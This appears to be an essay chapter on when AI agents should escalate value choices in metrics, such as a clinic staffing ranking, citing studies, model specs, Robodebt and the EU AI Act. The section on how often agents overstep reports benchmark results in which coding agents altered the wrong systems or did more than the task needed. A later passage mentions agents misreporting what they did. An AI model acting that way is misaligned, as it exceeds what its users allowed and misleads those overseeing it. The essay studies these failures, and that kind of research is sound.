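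Because an AI model tends to handle similar cases the same way, agents could spread one arbitrary rule across many institutions without anyone planning it. If hundreds of employers use the same agent to rank job applicants, its default way of scoring a blank field could count against the same person at every one.

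## Which choices should go to a person

An agent that asks about every gap in its instructions saves nobody much work, and an agent that never asks will make some decisions that belong to someone else. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, propose a rule for tasks where the agent's answer is either right or wrong. The agent should put the decision to a person when

chance of error × cost of an error > cost of asking

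If making an error is four times as bad as asking a question, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure. If sending the extra staff to the wrong clinic wastes 200 hours of their time, and phoning Clinic B for its missing complaint figure takes half an hour, the agent should phone unless it is at least 99.75% sure which clinic belongs first. There is a 45% chance that B's complaints are high enough to put it ahead of C, so the call is easily worth half an hour.

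### How well models follow the rule

An agent can misapply this rule by misjudging its own accuracy or by weighing the consequences badly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models for both faults, using records of real decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers called a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. In most runs, the prompt also gave the accuracy of a simple prediction in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

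When the models weren't told the costs, they behaved very differently from one another. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B acted more often than they escalated once accuracy passed about 55%. GPT-5-nano did so only above 91%, and the researchers' fitted line had Llama 3.3 70B escalating most cases even at 100%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would get far fewer escalations with the same instructions.

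The researchers also removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its behaviour. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. An average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but was 38 points too low for some loan applications and 27 points too high for some Wikipedia comments.

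Prompts helped models that could reason at length. When the researchers told the models that an error was four times as bad as escalating and let them reason for longer, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87% of the time, up from 65%, and Qwen3.5-9B did so 79% of the time, up from 62%. Training Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation helped more. It then made almost no mistakes, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

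But the trained model needed to be told how accurate the prediction was. Without that figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, then did the arithmetic correctly. At a cost ratio of four, its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to compare costs but not to estimate how often it was wrong. Stronger models have appeared since, so these thresholds are probably out of date. The differences between models are still a good reason to test a new one before relying on it to ask a person.

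### When no answer is correct

The rule relies on the probability of an error, but a weight isn't right or wrong in itself. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju define the right answer as whatever the person would have preferred, which suggests a way to extend the rule to weights. The agent could estimate the probability that the health manager would choose equal weights, and ask her only if it is unsure of her choice.

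Guessing the manager's answer works for the layout of a table, but less well for choices that decide which clinic gets the staff. She may have no preference until she learns what depends on the choice. The patients of the losing clinic would bear most of the harm from a wrong guess, so the agent can't judge that harm by how annoyed she would be. And if the law gives her the decision, the agent can't make it for her, even if it predicts her answer correctly.

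The researchers also tested six of the models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. The models escalated 68% to 100% of these cases, and information about accuracy made little difference. The researchers take this as a sign that models recognise when no objectively correct answer exists. The evidence is weaker for several of the models, because they escalated most decisions of any kind. Qwen3.5-9B is a better example, since it readily acted alone on the ordinary tasks but escalated about 68% of the dilemmas. However, these dilemmas are obviously moral questions, so the result may not extend to less obvious value choices, such as how to treat a blank cell in a spreadsheet.

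### A procedure for value choices

For a value choice, the agent can compute how the outcome differs between the defensible options and use that in place of the chance of error.

1. List the defensible options for each gap in the specification.
2. Compute the metric under each option.
3. Count the people or organisations whose outcome changes, and note what each stands to lose.
4. Check whether a law, an earlier decision or a fact that someone can obtain settles the choice.
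5. Ask, disclose a default, or only log the choice.

| What the agent finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| No option changes anyone's outcome | Logs the choice with the code |
| A law, earlier decision or available fact settles it | Follows it and cites it in the report |
| Outcomes change, but the loss is small and easy to reverse | Uses a default and states it, with its effect, at the top of the report |
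| Outcomes change, and the loss is serious or hard to reverse | Asks before anyone acts on the result |

Listing the options is the weakest step, because an agent can test only those it thinks of. In the football experiment, most of the common choices matched nothing on the researchers' list. A different model may list options that the agent would never choose. When there are many gaps, the agent can vary one at a time and then try combinations of those that matter, but this will miss choices that matter only in combination.

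Counting the people affected also takes some judgment, because one patient who loses a lung offer matters more than a thousand users whose posts move down one place. The person in charge can help by saying in advance what counts as serious. The health manager might say, "Ask me about anything that changes which clinic gets staff."

If law or policy rules out an option, the agent removes it from the list. For example, Regulation B prohibits discounting part-time earnings. If a choice is serious and nobody is available to make it, the agent can finish the calculations, but it should mark the result as provisional and keep it out of any program that would act on it.

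### The procedure applied to the clinics

The manager specified the measures, their scales and equal weights. This rules out the two of the original six calculations that changed the scales or the weights. The agent must still decide which kind of mean to use and how to handle ties, rounding and Clinic B's missing complaints.

Dropping B would defeat the purpose of the ranking. The agent should also reject a score of zero, because nothing suggests that B had no complaints, and nobody told the clinics they would be penalized for leaving a blank. That leaves two ways of handling the blank and two kinds of mean.

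| Clinic B's missing complaints | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Judge B on its other two measures | B first, 0.60 to 0.58 | C first, 0.570 to 0.566 |
| Use the mean of the other two clinics | C first, 0.58 to 0.557 | C first, 0.570 to 0.532 |

Clinic A comes last in all four cases. No two clinics tie, so the agent only has to log its tie-breaking rule and note that it ranked the clinics before rounding their scores.

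The choice between B and C matters, but the clinic's complaint rate may settle it. B overtakes C at 27 complaints per 1,000 visits with an arithmetic mean and at about 29 with a geometric one, so the choice of mean affects their ranking only if the rate falls between those figures. If the clinic can supply its rate over the phone, the manager probably won't need to choose between the means.

If the clinic has no figure, the agent should write to her:

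> Clinic B has no record of its complaints, and how I handle that gap decides which clinic comes first for the extra staff. If I judge B on waiting time and vacancies alone, it comes first, with 0.60 to C's 0.58. If I assume its complaints match the average of A and C, C comes first, with 0.58 to B's 0.56. B would come first if its true figure were above 27 complaints per 1,000 visits. With 40% of its posts empty, B may have had nobody free to log complaints. I used an ordinary average of the three scores. A geometric mean, which marks down uneven scores, would put C first under either assumption. Which assumption should I use, or would you rather split the staff between B and C? I won't send the ranking to the staffing team until you reply.

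The message shows the manager what each answer would do and leaves out the choices that change nothing. It also includes an option that no formula would produce.

### How often agents overstep

Current agents often guess when this procedure would have them ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of routine software operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. The agents did not need approval for each command. A program checked what had changed and counted a run as overstepping if the agent altered the wrong thing or did more than the task needed.

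| Model and surrounding software | Asked a question | Overstepped | Did only what was intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 27.0% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 46.3% | 36.8% |

These percentages cover all runs. The agent overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted. The models are smaller or older than today's best, and the tasks involved actions on computer systems, so the rates don't directly apply to implementing metrics.

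Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in OpenCode, an alternative that works with many models. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action. But the model overstepped equally often in both. In Codex, it stopped less often after only a plan or trial run and completed fewer tasks correctly, so the extra questions seem to have replaced those outcomes rather than the harmful guesses. A company that counts questions could mistake the increase for an improvement in safety.

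The agents responded to missing information much more than to danger. When the instruction named a unique target, 68% of the runs in which they acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 9% when the description was vaguest. They acted almost as often on shared systems (64%) as on contained ones (65.5%). They asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the intended action became less clear. An agent that sees three old branches can easily tell that it should ask which one is meant. Similarly, the agents in the prediction tasks noticed two unlabelled columns but rarely noticed that a scoring rule was missing. For metrics, this suggests that an agent is more likely to ask about a blank cell than about a weight nobody mentioned.

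### Writing more into the specification

People can avoid some questions by specifying more at the start. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people use ChatGPT to write a program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether resources could cover a set of requests. A third of them could start at once. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one that also covered what must always hold, what the program must never do, how to treat unusual cases and how to break ties. The researchers ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

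| Preparation | Average tests failed | Tie-breaking tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 8.3% |
| Short template | 19.7 | 0% |
| Long template | 11.4 | 0% |

The short template cut failures by only 9%, while the long one cut them by 47%. Tie-breaking failures disappeared even with the short template, perhaps because it asked people to describe the order of the output. People who wrote no specification overestimated the share of tests their code would pass by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated it by about 20.

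These figures may overstate the benefit. The groups clearly differed overall, but the long template's advantage was no longer statistically significant in an adjusted analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered "plausible domain rules" that the task description left out, and the long template's headings closely matched the kinds of rule tested. Some programs probably failed because they made a reasonable choice that differed from the researchers'. Even with the long template, only one of 24 programs passed every test.

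A useful template for a metric could be short, covering what to do about missing values, which scales and weights to use, how to combine the measures and how to break ties. The manager had already specified two of these, and a line on missing values would have made the agent's message unnecessary. But she may not know her answer until she sees a real case, so a template can't replace questions altogether.

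### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also give their models general guidance on when to ask. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told models to give a robust answer or a safe guess when a user's intent is unclear, stating assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". It also told them to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. For longer tasks, it said the model and user should agree in advance on a scope of autonomy, including what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agreement should also settle the most important uncertainties about the user's goals and values.

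OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version adds advice on using earlier conversations and other context to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

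Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes a similar approach. It tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to ask when something is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as asking a question and continuing with other work in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive action.

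Both companies discourage needless questions and link caution to actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI gives sending emails and deleting files as examples of side effects. Filling in Clinic B's blank does neither, so an agent could follow either company's guidance on side effects and still decide which clinic gets the staff without asking. If the agent followed OpenAI's advice to state its assumptions, the manager would at least know what it had done. OpenAI's assumption about the average person is reasonable when someone books a hotel, but there is no average view of how to weigh a long wait against an empty post.

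### Questions that people answer without reading

OpenAI warned that constant requests for confirmation could train people to approve everything. This may already be happening, as Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission requests, a figure Ji and colleagues cite. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to read the next one closely.

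Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. They point to approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. People who leave the work to a system lose the skills and knowledge of the situation they need to correct it. Much of this evidence comes from other kinds of automation and from users' own reports, so the size of the effect for today's agents is uncertain.

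These findings affect how an agent should ask. In the message to the manager, the agent asks her to choose between two assumptions without recommending either. Choosing takes more thought than approving a finished ranking. The agent could also ask for her choice before showing her any scores. Better wording would not have helped the VA staff who had a few hours for hundreds of reviews. An organisation can also give reviewers enough time, train them to recognise fatigue and rotate the job.

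Disclosing a default has a similar weakness, because it protects only people who read the report. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents depart from what people expect, such as overstepping their authority or misreporting what they did. The failures users considered most severe were also those they thought hardest to notice. Users were judging described scenarios, so the study didn't test what people actually catch, but the findings support putting an important default at the top of a report instead of in a log.

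### Should the decider see who gains?

The manager can see from the message which clinic each answer would favour. If she prefers Clinic C for some private reason, she knows which assumption to choose. Balaji and colleagues designed ForkSCOPE to avoid this problem. Its viewer shows researchers which choices vary most between analyses but hides how each option would change the result, so that reviewers judge the options on their merits.

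That is the right approach when researchers want to know whether referees are biased, because they shouldn't choose a method to get the answer they want. But in allocation, who benefits is often the reason for choosing a rule. The OPTN committee needed to know how many lungs type O patients would get to judge the blood-type curve, and its faulty simulation hid that number. If an agent had asked the committee only whether blood type and height should follow the same curve, it would have made the same mistake likely.

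An agent can often show how a choice affects groups without showing how it affects individuals. A lung committee needs to know what happens to type O patients, but not what happens to a particular patient of one of its members. Hiding names would achieve little with only three clinics, because the manager would recognise the one with 40% of its posts empty. The agent could instead ask her a general question before she sees any results: "If a clinic hasn't reported one measure, should I judge it on the other two or assume that it is average?" It could then show her the ranking and record her reason if she changes her answer. She could still correct a rule that had a bad effect, but she couldn't change it to favour a clinic without leaving a record.

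### Who has the authority to answer?

An agent usually asks whoever gave it the task, but that person may have no right to decide. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, shows that approval from senior people isn't enough either. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held annual totals. From 2016, an automated system compared the two. If a recipient didn't explain a difference, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

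Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $150. A woman has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming.

| Per fortnight | First half of the year | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit she received | $500 | None |
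| Benefit due on her actual income | $500 | None |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | $75 | Not claimed |

She received what she was entitled to. After averaging, she appears to have received $425 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $5,525. The average gives the right total for the year but doesn't match what she earned in any fortnight. Someone with steady earnings would have had no false debt, so the method did most harm to people with irregular work.

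Robodebt filled in missing payslips with an average, much as a program might fill in Clinic B's blank. But the law already ruled this out, because entitlement depended on income in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. Ministers backed the scheme anyway, and in November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. An agent has to check the law before it escalates a choice like this, because a minister would have given it an answer but could not authorise what the statute didn't allow.

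The US Supreme Court upheld a different use of imputation in *Utah v. Evans* (2002). In the 2000 census, the Census Bureau received no form from some addresses and could not establish how many people lived there, even after repeated visits. It filled these gaps by copying the details of a similar address nearby. This added about 1.2 million people, or 0.4% of the national total. It raised North Carolina's count by more than Utah's, and North Carolina gained a seat in the House of Representatives as a result.

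Utah argued that the law banned this method as a form of sampling and that the method violated the Constitution's requirement of an "actual Enumeration". The Court rejected both arguments. It stressed that the Bureau had tried to reach every household, that the method affected a tiny share of the population, and that the alternative was less accurate. Leaving the addresses out would also have been a guess, because it would have counted them as empty. The Court thought manipulation unlikely in these circumstances.

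Both agencies filled gaps with estimates that changed who got what. The Census Bureau had legal authority to choose its methods and used imputation after other efforts had failed. In Australia, officials could have sought fortnightly pay records from employers, as staff had often done before, but under the scheme welfare recipients had to disprove the estimate.

More generally, programmers can change a policy when they translate it into code, often without the agency knowing. The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this problem in *Technological Due Process* (2008). US agencies usually have to announce a new rule and invite comments before they adopt it, but a change made in code can skip these steps. Citron's examples included the Colorado benefits system with the question about beggars, in which programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules. She proposed that agencies record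 how their systems reach each decision, test the software, and not automate policies that have never gone through the rule-making process.

An agency can't consult the public on every rounding rule. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan suggest which technical choices need public input. Clear candidates are choices that turn a vague word such as "appropriate" into a fixed number, or that favor one kind of error over another. The order behind the VA contract review told agencies to end contracts "where appropriate", and Lavingia decided in his prompt what that meant. He could have answered any clarifying question, but his answers wouldn't have shown that he was entitled to set the policy. An AI agent in that position should tell the user that the choice seems to belong to the department, and record who made it.

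The EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret their output, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. The organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include credit scoring and school admissions, but a simple lottery program that follows rules written by people would probably not count as AI under the Act.

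These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The oversight duty mainly concerns people who monitor a finished system and can reject its results. A loan officer with that power could overrule a score for an applicant with an empty credit file, but the Act doesn't specify who should have decided how many points an empty file gets.
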